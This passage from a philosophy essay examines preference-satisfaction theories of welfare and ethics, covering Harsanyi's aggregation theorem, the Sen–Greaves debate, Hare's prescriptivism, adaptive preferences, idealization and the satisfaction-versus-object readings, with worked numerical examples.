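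People may also reject it when they disagree about the facts. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, describes a valley where a river will soon flood one side and ruin the farmers there. The farmers on the other side will grow rich because they have lost their competitors. The government could prevent the flood by taxing everyone, which would leave all the farmers in modest comfort. But each farmer thinks the water will probably go the other way. Suppose comfort has a utility of 0.7, wealth 1 and ruin 0, and each farmer is 80 per cent sure of escaping. Everyone then prefers the flood, because each expects a utility of 0.8 from it. But half of them will be ruined, so average utility will be 0.5. Broome considers the flood the worse option, although everyone prefers it.

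Broome is nevertheless inclined to think that the government shouldn't build the defences, because everyone is against them. In his view, democracy is a good reason to respect people's preferences, but it doesn't make the preferred option better. Disagreement about probabilities also limits the theorem, because the proof used probabilities that everybody shares, whereas in Savage's theory each person has their own. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well to Savage's framework, which economists regard as the standard one.

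The second premise has ethical consequences when we apply it to society, although it looks like only a demand for consistency. Suppose the fund can pay for Ruth's garden or Carl's garage but not both, and that the two have equal weight. Then W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) are both ½. A coin toss between them is also worth ½, so by the theorem it is no better than giving the money to Ruth. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better, because it gives both people a fair chance. A town that ignored this kind of fairness might be doing something wrong, even though a person who ignored it when choosing between two holidays for herself would not be.

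The premises also leave the weights open. The ranking W = 10u₁ + u₂ satisfies all three, and it would suit Robbins's Brahmin, with his supposed tenfold capacity for happiness. Harsanyi's original version was weaker still, because it required only that society be indifferent when everyone is. Harsanyi wrote that a further postulate would be needed to guarantee that nobody's utility had a negative weight.

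Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by assuming impartiality, which means that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This premise is ethical, though it is hard to think of a more modest one. It also requires knowing when Ruth and Carl are at the same level. Their separate choices between gambles can't show this. We can stretch either person's scale and shrink that person's weight to match, so we need a common scale before we can say that two weights are equal.

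Harsanyi thought that such comparisons are factual. If two people are alike in every way we can observe, we can suppose without contradiction that one gets more satisfaction from the same income, but he thought inductive logic excludes this hypothesis because it is groundless. He admitted that the argument is weaker when people differ observably. This is probably a good reply to the Brahmin, who had no evidence for his tenfold capacity. It is less help with Ruth and Carl, who want different things. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed instead that ethical judgements help to fix the scale, so that a benefit to Carl counts as bigger than one to Ruth partly because it is better to bring it about. On this view the sum can't be evidence for the ethical judgement, because we used the judgement to set the numbers. The philosopher Jake Nebel disagrees and prefers the view that people have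 some independent way of comparing.

Harsanyi thought that part of his result would hold even without comparisons of people's utilities. A rational person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if she assigned a probability to every hypothesis, whether or not she has evidence for that probability. Likewise, a moral person who accepts his premises must act as if she compared people's utilities. The clerk may say she has no idea whether Ruth's garden matters more than Carl's garage, but if she accepts the premises, her decisions will imply a rate at which she trades one for the other.

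### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Bentham wanted to add up happiness, and modern utilitarians who aren't hedonists want to add up welfare. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi had added up something else, an objection John Weymark developed in 1991. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen accepted the theorems as mathematics but denied that they support utilitarianism. He called the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how we can write a ranking in numbers but not what the numbers stand for. Fleurbaey and Mongin add that many economists who already disliked utilitarianism endorsed Sen's criticism without examining it further.

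We can see the objection with numbers. Suppose that Ruth and Carl each have some amount of welfare w, and that both are cautious, so that each is indifferent between 25 units for certain and a coin toss between 100 units and none. The utility function u = √w fits this, because √25 = 5 and ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. Consider two outcomes:

| | Ruth's welfare | Carl's welfare | Total welfare | √w for Ruth + √w for Carl |
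|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Outcome 2 | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian prefers outcome 1, but with equal weights Harsanyi's formula W = u₁ + u₂ becomes √w₁ + √w₂ and ranks outcome 2 higher. Both people satisfy the axioms, yet W adds up the square roots of their welfare rather than welfare itself. This makes W prioritarian rather than utilitarian. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is.

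Turning W back into utilitarianism requires what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives more expected welfare. Utility would then increase linearly with welfare. The hypothesis implies that staking all their welfare on a fair game of double or quits is no worse for a person than keeping it, which Broome finds implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for the hypothesis. Given impartiality and the theorem, everyone must have the same utility scale and therefore the same correct attitude to risk in welfare. If only one attitude can be correct, neutrality towards risk seems less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution.

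Harsanyi never really answered Sen. He replied that Sen wanted people to make decisions like good utilitarians while using terminology that disguised the fact. Greaves gave him a better defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2016). She accepts that the theorems by themselves establish only a weighted sum, but she asks what it meant to say, in the example above, that Ruth has 100 units of welfare and that this is four times 25. We have a fairly good idea of when one life goes better than another, but perhaps not of how much better.

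Greaves compares this to a team moving cubic packages of different sizes. They can all tell which of two packages is bigger, but they may wonder whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the length of a side, but not if it means twice the volume. Ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which is meant. She thinks the meaning of "well-being" was probably unsettled in the same way before the 1940s. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to make the word precise by tying it to gambles, much as a physics textbook may define "mass" as rest mass. Sen's question whether utility really is welfare would then be a question about words.

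Greaves's argument depends on what besides gambles could fix the scale. She considers counting the just-distinguishable steps of pleasure between two states, or using some quantity in the brain, such as how fast certain neurons fire. Both methods assume hedonism, and neither necessarily tracks how much a change matters to the person. Gambles have some connection with that, since someone who will risk a lot for a change presumably regards it as important. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list further methods. One that seems harder to dismiss is to judge directly that exchanging a bare yard for gravel is as good for Ruth as exchanging gravel for a garden, and to build a scale from many such judgements. Sen had appealed to introspection of roughly this kind. He and Greaves disagree mainly about whether these judgements are definite enough to yield numbers or only seem to be.

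One consequence of the theorem doesn't depend on the outcome of the dispute. Ruth and Carl would each take a fair gamble between 100 units and none as willingly as 25 for certain. Without mentioning units, we could describe this as a gamble between the best life and the worst, taken as willingly as a middling life. With equal weights, the theorem then implies that a town where one person has the best life and the other the worst is exactly as good as a town where both have the middling one, since the utilities have the same sum (10 + 0 = 5 + 5). So an egalitarian who is more averse to inequality between people than to risk in her own life has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises, whatever "welfare" means. This is a substantive ethical result, and Greaves's defence doesn't make it any more neutral.

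Harsanyi called these numbers amounts of satisfaction, which raises a further puzzle. His 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* defined a person's utility as the degree to which their experiences and circumstances satisfy their informed preferences. The title of an article in *Utilitas*, "Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction", names two quantities that are easy to confuse. A builder who finishes half a bridge has brought about half of what the town wanted, but the town may value half a bridge no more than none. Ruth's 0.7 for gravel measures where gravel comes between her best and worst outcomes when she chooses between gambles, not how much of a garden exists.

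The number also depends on which outcomes we choose as the ends of the scale. Suppose we add a rubbish tip to Ruth's list, as far below the bare yard as the yard is below the garden. If we make the tip the new zero and keep the garden at 1, the gravel goes from 0.7 to 0.85, even though neither the gravel nor Ruth's mind has changed. On the definition used here, a preference for one state over another is either satisfied or not, and utility measures the relative strength of preferences rather than how much satisfaction a state contains.

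### Excluding malice

If every preference goes into the sum, so does Carl's wish to see his neighbour bankrupt. Suppose that, on a common scale, staying solvent is worth 10 to the neighbour and the bankruptcy is worth 1 to Carl. Solvency then outweighs bankruptcy by 10 to 1. But if ten other people on the street come to want him bankrupt as much as Carl does, bankruptcy outweighs solvency by 11 to 10.

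Harsanyi wouldn't accept this. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (1977, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982), he excluded clearly antisocial preferences from the sum, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. With that rule, the score in the crowded street becomes 10 to 0. He argued that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards Carl could oblige anyone to help him hurt a third person out of malice. In his view, Carl remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered. In 1988 Harsanyi went further and proposed excluding "external" preferences, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's term for preferences about what other people should get.

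The exclusion doesn't follow from the rest of the theory, though most people will probably approve of it. Harsanyi's other filter removes mistakes. If a patient with pneumonia asks for a drug that won't work, Harsanyi counts what the patient would want if he knew the medical facts. He also sets aside "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands, or tastes that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable. Carl may pass all these tests, since he may know exactly what bankruptcy will do to his neighbour and want it wholeheartedly for that reason. If so, more information won't change what he wants, and excluding his preference requires a judgement that malice deserves no weight.

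That judgement applies to Carl's motive rather than to the outcome he prefers. If he wants the neighbour gone only because he would like to buy the house cheaply, his preference isn't malicious and stays in the sum, even though the outcome and the utility number are the same. Someone therefore has to examine Carl's motives and decide which are acceptable.

The exclusion also conflicts with the Pareto premise. Suppose the neighbour has died without family, and Carl would like to smash his gravestone. Everyone else is indifferent, so by the Pareto premise smashing it makes the world better. But if Carl's malice doesn't count, smashing it doesn't make the world better. Harsanyi must therefore apply the premise only to preferences that pass his filter. In 1955 he had seen where this could lead. He remarked that readers could take his postulates to be about the preferences people *ought* to have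 by some ethical standard, but that this would deprive the postulates of most of their individualistic meaning.

### Hare and the word "ought"

Hare thought he could deal with Carl using only logic and the facts, without an ethical filter. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he argued that "ought", in its moral sense, has two features that anyone who understands the word must accept. It is prescriptive, so a person who sincerely says "I ought to do this" is telling himself to do it and will do it if he can. It is also universalisable, so anyone who makes the judgement about one case must make it about every case with the same general features, no matter who is in which position. Neither feature restricts what people may want. Hare called the combined view universal prescriptivism.

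In Hare's main example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put debtors in prison. B would like to say that he ought to have A imprisoned. If he does, universalisability commits him to saying that C ought to have B imprisoned, and prescriptivity turns this into "let C put me in prison". B doesn't want that, so he can't sincerely make the original judgement. The argument applies even if B has no debts, because he still has to consider a case in which the positions are reversed.

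In 1963 Hare admitted that the argument fails against some people. He imagined a Nazi so devoted to exterminating Jews that he sincerely wants to be killed himself if he turns out to be a Jew. Such a person, whom Hare called a fanatic, willingly universalises his prescription. Hare thought that few Nazis would be willing to do this if they imagined it vividly, but he had no logical objection to one who was.

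*Moral Thinking* (1981) contains a stronger argument, which takes account of how strongly people want things. Carl knows that if he were in his neighbour's place, with the neighbour's preferences, he would want very strongly not to go bankrupt. According to Hare, he can't fully know this without *now* having an equally strong preference that he not go bankrupt if he is ever in that place. The philosopher Allan Gibbard later called this the conditional reflection principle. Hare supported it partly by an observation about the word "I". If I think of the ruined man as *me*, I already care about what he wants, because I don't regard my own preferences as a stranger would.

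Carl wants the ruin with strength 1, and he now also has a preference of strength 10 against it for the case in which he is the neighbour. He must find one prescription that he can accept for both cases, and he will choose it as he does when his own desires conflict, by following the stronger one. In Hare's own example, someone wants to park a car where another person has left a bicycle. If the driver takes on the cyclist's mild wish that nobody move the bicycle, his own stronger wish to park will outweigh it, so he may move the bicycle. When more people are involved, the thinker takes on all their preferences and adds up their strengths.

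The result is preference utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. The equal weights come from universalisability, which forbids Carl to give a preference extra weight because it is his. Comparisons between people become comparisons between desires that one person now has. Hare therefore claimed that the meaning of a word and some psychological facts imply what Harsanyi had to assume.

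This also changes what Hare says about fanatics. A Nazi who fully represented what his victims want would acquire all their preferences, and his own would almost certainly be too weak to outweigh them. If a fanatic's desire were strong enough, satisfying it would be right on utilitarian grounds, but Hare didn't think such a case would occur. He thought people should bring up their children on simple principles against cruelty and not calculate each time. He treated sadistic pleasures similarly. The Roman crowd's enjoyment of the arena counts, he argued, but chariot races would have entertained them without killing anyone. That may be true of Rome, but the argument depends on there being a harmless alternative. With eleven haters on the street, and no substitute that would please them as much, bankruptcy is still the best outcome by Hare's calculation.

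### How much of this is logic?

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), doubted the step from knowing another person's suffering to wanting it to stop. A cruel torturer understands very well what his victim feels, which distinguishes him from someone who is merely brutal or indifferent. Hare's reply was that he had claimed only that the torturer must prefer not to be tortured *if he is ever in that position*, not that knowledge makes people kind. Most torturers do prefer this, but they refuse to universalise.

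But even the narrower claim seems open to counterexamples. A healthy person may know that if he were addicted to morphine he would want it desperately, and still prefer now that nobody give it to him then. He understands the desire but doesn't adopt it. Hare could answer that only the preferences of a fully prudent person count, one who has faced the facts and gives due weight to both present and later desires. That might exclude the addict's craving. But it would also replace some people's preferences with idealised ones before the derivation begins, and it raises the question of why prudence should be the standard rather than what people actually want.

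Hare's argument also needs Carl's two preferences to conflict. G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson pointed out in the 1980s that the preferences are about different situations. Carl wants the neighbour ruined as things are, and he wants not to be ruined in an imaginary situation where he is the neighbour. These don't conflict, just as wanting an umbrella if it rains doesn't conflict with not wanting one if it stays dry. Hare could answer that universalisability creates the conflict, because Carl must give the same verdict on both situations and so can't have both wishes. That seems correct, but it shows only that Carl must give something up. Hare still has to explain why it should be whatever has the smaller total strength.

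In the street with eleven haters, Carl must find one verdict for all twelve positions. He mildly wants the ruin in eleven of them and desperately opposes it in one. If he added up the strengths of these desires, he would accept the ruin. If he tried to avoid the largest single frustration, he would reject it. Both verdicts apply to every position alike, so both are universalisable, and the logic of "ought" doesn't determine which he should reach. Hare has to answer that a prudent person adds up strengths when his own desires conflict, and that Carl must now treat everyone's desires as his own. But Hare makes a further claim if he says that a life full of small satisfactions makes up for one terrible frustration, and another if he says that small satisfactions for eleven people make up for a terrible frustration to somebody else.

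"What if I were in his shoes?" (Wlodek Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg, 1996) considered another way to close the gap, based on an idea of the philosopher Zeno Vendler. Perhaps the case in which Carl is the neighbour is the same situation seen from a different place in it. His preferences would then be about the same thing and really would conflict. But Hare's argument needed both universalisability and Carl's imagining himself in the other man's place. If there is only one situation, universalisability has no second case to extend Carl's verdict to, and the argument has to rely on the imagining alone.

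Hare could insist that people who don't reason in his way aren't asking a moral question in his sense, but he accepted that anyone can decline to ask one. An amoralist who never says that he ought or ought not to do anything doesn't contradict himself when he ruins his neighbour. Hare argued against living like that on the grounds that parents who want their child to be happy would do better to teach the child moral principles, since amoralists usually get on badly with other people. Whether this argument gives Carl a reason to live morally depends on how likely he is to get away with not doing so.

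## Arguments that preference satisfaction takes an ethical side, 1965–2009

Harsanyi and Hare tried to derive an ethical theory from preferences. During the same decades, other philosophers argued that anyone who starts from preferences has already taken an ethical position. Most of them accepted that the definition of satisfaction leaves open what people want, but they objected to using satisfaction as the only measure of how well a life goes or of what people owe each other.

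### Counting wants whatever their object

In *Political Argument* (1965), the British philosopher Brian Barry distinguished want-regarding principles from ideal-regarding ones. A want-regarding principle takes people's wants as they are and considers only how far a policy satisfies them and who gets the satisfaction, while an ideal-regarding principle may also rank some wants above others. Suppose a town owns a plot that could hold a library or a car park, and more residents want the car park. An official following a want-regarding principle would build the car park, but one who thinks reading improves people might build the library anyway.

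The first clerk decides by a principle that gives no weight to what a want is for. She seems more neutral than her colleague because she takes no view of parking or reading, but some residents think that what a want is for should have weight. If her colleague must defend the claim that reading is worth more than parking, the first clerk must defend the claim that reading's worth is irrelevant to the decision. Barry connected want-regarding principles with the classical liberal belief that the state exists to satisfy whatever wants people have, and not to make them good. Plato and many religious people would reject that belief.

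A defender of preference satisfaction might reply that there is no other standard to go by. Michael Philips, in Philosophy Now, calls this one of the theory's main attractions. Nobody has proved that truth matters more than friendship, but everyone wants their preferences satisfied, so preference satisfaction looks like the default. A sceptic might add that people who call something valuable are only expressing a preference.

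Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, largely shares the sceptic's doubt about objective values but denies that preferences therefore determine what is valuable. In his example, Jones thinks it wrong to electrocute sheep. Even if Jones is expressing a preference, his reason is that it hurts them, not that he would prefer people not to do it. He can consistently think it would still be wrong if he came to want it. The clerk's reply also seems to undermine itself, because if nobody can defend a claim about what is valuable, nobody can defend the claim that satisfying preferences is valuable.

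### Strength and urgency

An official who counts wants also has to weigh them, and the obvious weight is how strongly people hold them. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, objected with the example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. If the strength of a preference determined what he could ask of others, his claim to help with the monument would be at least as strong as his claim to food. Most people think it is weaker, even if both kinds of help would be equally burdensome to give. They apparently judge claims by urgency rather than by strength of preference.

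A utilitarian could say that officials should favour food because almost everyone wants to eat and hardly anyone wants to build a monument. That is probably true of general policies, but it doesn't help with one man whose preferences the official knows. A better reply is that giving him food would be pointless, because he would sell £50 of groceries to buy stone. But Scanlon could accept this and say that the man's need for food may determine how much other people should give him, even if his preferences determine how he uses it. If he were well fed and wanted a £5,000 monument, he couldn't ask the town for £5,000.

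Scanlon was less confident about what to use instead. He called a standard objective if it doesn't rest solely on the preferences of the people affected, but the reasons for using one seemed to him inconclusive and possibly circular. It would be circular, for instance, to call food urgent because people have a strong claim to it and then explain the claim by the urgency. He considered the possibility that urgency is "a construct put together for the purposes of moral argument", which people with different preferences can all accept. His example is good evidence that most people don't weigh claims by strength of preference, but weaker evidence that they are right.

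### Fair shares

Egalitarians have a further problem if they want to make people equally satisfied. Ronald Dworkin considered several versions of this goal in the first part of "What Is Equality?" (1981). In the version that he called equality of overall success, the town distributes money so that all residents have equally good lives by their own standards. His argument against it has four steps:

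- Two people with the same health, work and income may rate their lives very differently. Ruth may think hers is going well, while Carl thinks his is a failure because he has never owned a racing team.
- That difference alone doesn't entitle Carl to more money. The town should count only what he can *reasonably* regret about his life.
- Nobody can reasonably regret missing a life that would have used up more than their fair share of resources.
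- So the town has to know what a fair share is before it can tell whether Carl has fallen short.

If the town knows that already, it can simply hand out fair shares, and measuring anyone's success adds nothing.

In 1989 the philosopher Richard Arneson defended a version that avoids the third step, in which people get equal *opportunities* to satisfy their preferences. If Carl cultivated his taste for racing teams when he could have stayed content with bicycles, he has had his opportunity and must bear the cost. This version needs no prior theory of fair shares of money, but it assumes that people should pay for the tastes they choose, which is also a claim about fairness. Dworkin's argument doesn't apply to utilitarians, because they want the largest total satisfaction rather than equal satisfaction, and so need to know only how much another pound would produce for each person. He and other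 egalitarians would object that utilitarians ignore fair shares altogether.

### One scale for different lives

John Rawls thought that even the comparison of satisfaction between people has an ethical cost. In *Social unity and primary goods*, which he wrote for the 1982 collection edited by Sen and Williams, he examined a formula that he took from Kenneth Arrow:

w = u(x, y).

Here x stands for a person's circumstances, such as property, rights and opportunities, and y stands for the person's own features, including talents, desires and ultimate aims. The result w is the person's overall satisfaction. Citizens must all agree on the function u if they are to settle questions of justice with this formula.

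Suppose u gives Ruth 70 and Carl 40. Carl must then agree that Ruth's situation is better than his, all things considered, and that he would rather be her, with her aims. If he could raise his own score by changing y, for example by giving up racing for gardening, he would have reason to do it. Rawls called people who think like this "bare persons", because they would drop any attachment or loyalty for a higher score. He thought that real people are committed to particular ways of life and judge other lives from that standpoint. He imagined a society in which one group loves contemplating nature, the other loves risk and competition, and each finds the other's way of life distasteful. The two groups share no ranking of whole lives, so they have no common u.

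We might answer that the clerk can compare Ruth's satisfaction with Carl's without asking either to want the other's life. Carl can admit that Ruth gets more of what she wants and still be glad he isn't her. This is plausible if her number only measures how far people's wants are satisfied. But Carl may ask why a lower number should entitle anyone to more help. If the clerk answers that people with lower numbers have worse lives, she again relies on a ranking of lives that Carl doesn't share.

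Rawls proposed to compare people instead by primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which he thought citizens need whatever their aims. In the formula for this index, g = f(x, p), he replaced the personal features y with p, a description of citizens as free and equal that is the same for everyone. Citizens then have to adjust their aims to the share they can expect. He wrote that "desires and wants, however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice." This alternative isn't neutral either, and Rawls didn't claim that it was. He also conceded that his comparison doesn't show utilitarianism to be false or incoherent.

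### A standard for people who disagree

Defenders of preference satisfaction can use this disagreement about how to live to argue for their view, and Rawls himself sketched their case. If the state promoted a single religious or artistic ideal, there would be no reason to expect its institutions to stay democratic. Citizens with opposed aims may still accept satisfaction as a common goal, because it includes whatever each of them wants.

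Robert Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) gives a practical defence of relying on preferences. Critics often complain that utilitarians are cold and impersonal. Goodin, a political theorist, agreed that this is a fault in a friend, but he thought impersonality appropriate in officials, who make decisions for thousands of strangers about whom they know only averages and have to justify those decisions to everybody. His argument gives officials good reasons to rely on preferences, but these are ethical reasons because they concern what people in public office should do.

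Lenman considers a version of the defence in which a government stays neutral between contested moral views, as it does between religions, by recording them only as preferences and endorsing none. He points out that most philosophers who want a neutral state count utilitarianism among the contested views. A resident who says that a forest has value apart from anyone's wishes is making a claim about the forest. If a clerk records that claim as a preference worth £10, she replaces the resident's view of why the forest matters with her own.

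Amartya Sen had proved in 1970 that even the Pareto principle can conflict with a small amount of personal freedom. Suppose there is one copy of a rude novel. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have his neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, because it might make him less prudish, but she would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. Suppose also that each is free to decide whether to read it.

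- If the choice is between the prude's reading it and nobody's reading it, he decides, so nobody's reading it is better.
- If the choice is between the neighbour's reading it and nobody's reading it, she decides, so her reading it is better.
- Both would rather he read it than she did, so by the Pareto principle his reading it is better than hers.

Her reading it therefore beats nobody's reading it, which beats his reading it, which beats hers. No ranking can satisfy all three requirements. Some writers think the two could remove the problem by agreeing that he reads it and she doesn't. Rawls rejected such deals for the basic liberties, which he thought people can't sign away. Deciding between these answers requires a view about what rights are for, which the preferences don't supply.

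Lenman takes a more modest defence from the philosopher Donald Hubin. Almost every moral outlook gives some weight to whether people get what they want, so people who disagree about everything else can accept preferences as one input to a decision. Hubin compares this with voting, which is a sensible way to decide some matters even though nobody thinks that a majority makes a policy right by voting for it. People then have to decide by political argument which matters those are. Hubin also speculates that cost-benefit analysis might fail its own test, because people may be willing to pay to live in a society that doesn't use it for everything.

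### Preferences shaped by deprivation

The objections so far have taken people's preferences as given. In his chapter of the Sen and Williams volume, Jon Elster considered preferences that people have because they can't get anything better. He called them "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have adjusted them to their options without noticing.

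Elster asked whether the Industrial Revolution was a good thing for the people who lived through it. Suppose that villagers wanted little and mostly got it, and that those who moved to factory towns earned more but came to want more still. We can illustrate his case with invented totals of satisfaction:

| | By the villagers' preferences | By the factory workers' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Village life | 100 | 40 |
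| Early factory town | 70 | 80 |
| Richer industrial society | 60 | 120 |

The villagers' satisfaction is 100, and they think they live in the best of the three worlds. After the change, the same people's satisfaction is 80, but they wouldn't go back, because village life would now give them only 40. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to oppose the change. A utilitarian who has only rankings can't decide, because the people rank village life higher before the change and their new life higher after it.

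Elster found it unacceptable to oppose the change on these grounds. His argument requires that the villagers were content only because they couldn't imagine anything else, and that a gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss in satisfaction. He remarked that we wouldn't want to solve social problems with tranquillisers, and thought it no better if people tranquillise themselves.

It isn't easy to tell which preferences are adaptive. A Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can have is also content with little, and Elster regarded him as free. Elster therefore suggested a test. If a person's options shrink, they may reasonably become indifferent between two things, but they shouldn't reverse their preference. A fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries has no reason to switch when he turns away from the grapes. The test doesn't restrict what people may want, so a preference theorist could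 adopt it. But Elster admitted that he couldn't say what makes a preference autonomous, and someone who passes the test may still have adapted in other ways.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the point to poor women in India. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cited a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Sen thought the widows were generally worse off and had learned not to complain. The survey measured reported health, not preferences, but preferences may well be distorted in the same way. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described Jayamma, who had carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men there earned more and could be promoted, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum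 concluded that governments should secure a list of basic capabilities for everyone, including bodily health and control over one's own surroundings, whether or not people ask for them.

Critics can accuse Nussbaum of paternalism because someone has to choose what goes on that list. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argued that a preference formed by adaptation can give a person good reasons if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who loses a leg and comes to prefer chess to football needn't be making a mistake. This is a good reply for the chess player, but in Jayamma's case we would have to know what she would endorse if she had seen women earn the same as men, and we can't infer that from her present preferences.

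### Correcting preferences

Preference theorists can answer many objections by counting what people *would* want under better conditions. Harsanyi did this when he set aside preferences based on mistakes, before he also excluded malicious ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" relies on a similar correction.

But with each correction the theory loses more of its original appeal, which was that it makes sense to bring about what people want. Sen and Williams point out that people may never come to want what they would want if they were better informed, and may then be dissatisfied with the policy that is supposed to satisfy them. Philips gives the example of a child in a remote village in New Guinea who would be happier on a ranch in Montana. She may be better off there, but she can't have wanted it, because she doesn't know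 what a ranch is.

David Enoch asked what justifies the correction at all in "Why Idealize?" (2005). His argument can be put in three steps:

- We normally improve the conditions of a judgement because we want to track something that doesn't depend on it. We take a thermometer out of the sun because the air has a temperature whether we read it or not.
- On a pure preference view, nothing is good for Ruth independently of her preferences. Her preferences make things good for her.
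- So there is nothing for her improved preferences to track, and the theorist needs some other reason to trust them more than her actual ones.

Enoch considered other reasons for correcting preferences and rejected them. A theorist might say that the correction gives more plausible results, but that would be an ad hoc repair. Or the theorist might say that people correct their own preferences, for example by reading about a city before they move there. Enoch thought people do this because they suppose there is something to find out about what is worth choosing, which a pure preference view denies.

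David Sobel replied in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) that information has a different role. Suppose Millie, this time unaware that the milk is spoiled, reaches for the carton because she wants what she imagines is in it. If her concerns are what matter, we should ask how she feels about the actual contents, and she can't have an attitude to those until she knows what they are. So we give her the facts to find out what she prefers, and we needn't assume that some drinks are worth wanting independently of anyone's preferences.

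Poorly informed wants are therefore a smaller problem for preference theorists than Enoch suggested. But Sobel's reply covers only information about the thing a person wants. It gives no reason to prefer the wishes people would have if they were calmer, kinder or more impartial, so it doesn't deal with Carl's malice. Information can also change people without correcting any mistake, as when somebody learns in detail how sausages are made and loses their appetite for a dinner they would have enjoyed.

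### The forest or the satisfaction

*Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996) distinguishes two readings of preference utilitarianism that differ over where value lies. On the satisfaction reading, which Jan Österberg defended, it is good in itself that people's preferences are satisfied. On the object reading, which Wlodek Rabinowicz defended, the things that people prefer for their own sake are good in themselves. If people want a rainforest to survive for its own sake, the forest's survival is good in itself on the object reading, while on the satisfaction reading it is the satisfaction of their preference that is good in itself.

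These come to the same thing only while people's preferences stay fixed, so that they get their wish exactly when the forest survives. But preferences could change. Zinke notes in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Suppose a timber company offers a region's residents a harmless drug that would make them stop caring about the forest and care just as much about a pine plantation, which the company would then plant in its place. The forest matters 10 to them now, and the plantation would matter 10 after the drug. The company would also pay them money that satisfies other preferences worth 2. We count only preferences that people hold at the time.

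| | Satisfaction reading | Object reading, by the residents' present preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the forest | 10 | 10 |
| Take the drug and fell the forest | 10 + 2 = 12 | 2 |

The residents should take the drug on the satisfaction reading but refuse it on the object reading, provided they want the forest to survive even if they stop caring about it. A defender of the satisfaction reading could also count the residents' past preferences. Felling the forest would then frustrate their old wish, and whether they should take the drug would depend on how much weight abandoned wishes get.

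*Värde grundat på preferens* (Rabinowicz 1996), a Swedish article on the same dispute, gives several arguments for the object reading. Someone who wants to understand relativity out of pure curiosity cares about understanding relativity, and may not care about having one more satisfied preference. Rabinowicz also adapts an argument from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. If all we wanted was for our preferences to be satisfied, we would have no other preferences, and so nothing to satisfy. The satisfaction theorist therefore needs people to keep pursuing things that the theory says have no value.

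Österberg's reading fits better with the idea of a benevolent spectator, who can wish people well without wanting what they want. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) think it comes from a simpler belief, that getting what one wants is what makes a life go well. They deny that the object reading is a form of utilitarianism, because on that reading a world with no conscious beings could be valuable if people in our world prefer it to exist for its own sake. Rabinowicz replies that people's actual preferences determine which things are valuable in every possible case. He compares this to how the standard metre fixed a length. If the bar in Paris had been longer, his umbrella would still have been a metre long, in our sense of "metre". He grants, though, that these values are relative to the preferences from which we judge, so residents who had already taken the drug would presumably judge differently.

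The choice between the two readings may matter less if we are concerned only with how well off people are. Van Weelden (2018) notes in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* that both readings can imply the same conclusion about how well a person's life is going, though they differ on what is good for the person and why.

Neither reading is neutral. On the satisfaction reading, getting what we want is good in itself, but the things we want are not. Few people see their own aims this way. On the object reading, the theorist adopts everyone's aims, including Carl's. If Carl wants the neighbour's ruin for its own sake, and would still want it after careful thought, the ruin has some value in itself, though the neighbour's own wishes may make staying solvent more valuable.

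### Preferences as evidence

Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, proposed that economists treat preferences as evidence about welfare, rather than treating their satisfaction as what welfare consists in. In their view, a person's preferences are evidence only if the person is choosing with their own benefit in mind, knows the relevant facts, and judges them well, or at least better than the economist would. If Ruth meets these conditions and spends £200 on a shed rather than a holiday, the economist can infer that the shed will probably do her more good, without needing a theory of what her good consists in.

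This gives a simple answer to Enoch's question. If preferences are evidence of something else, then better-informed preferences are better evidence. It also explains why some preferences shouldn't count as benefits. Someone who would pay £10 to protect a rainforest they will never visit is probably thinking of the forest, not themselves. An economist who adds that £10 to a total of human welfare has misread the evidence, though the wish may be a good reason to protect the forest.

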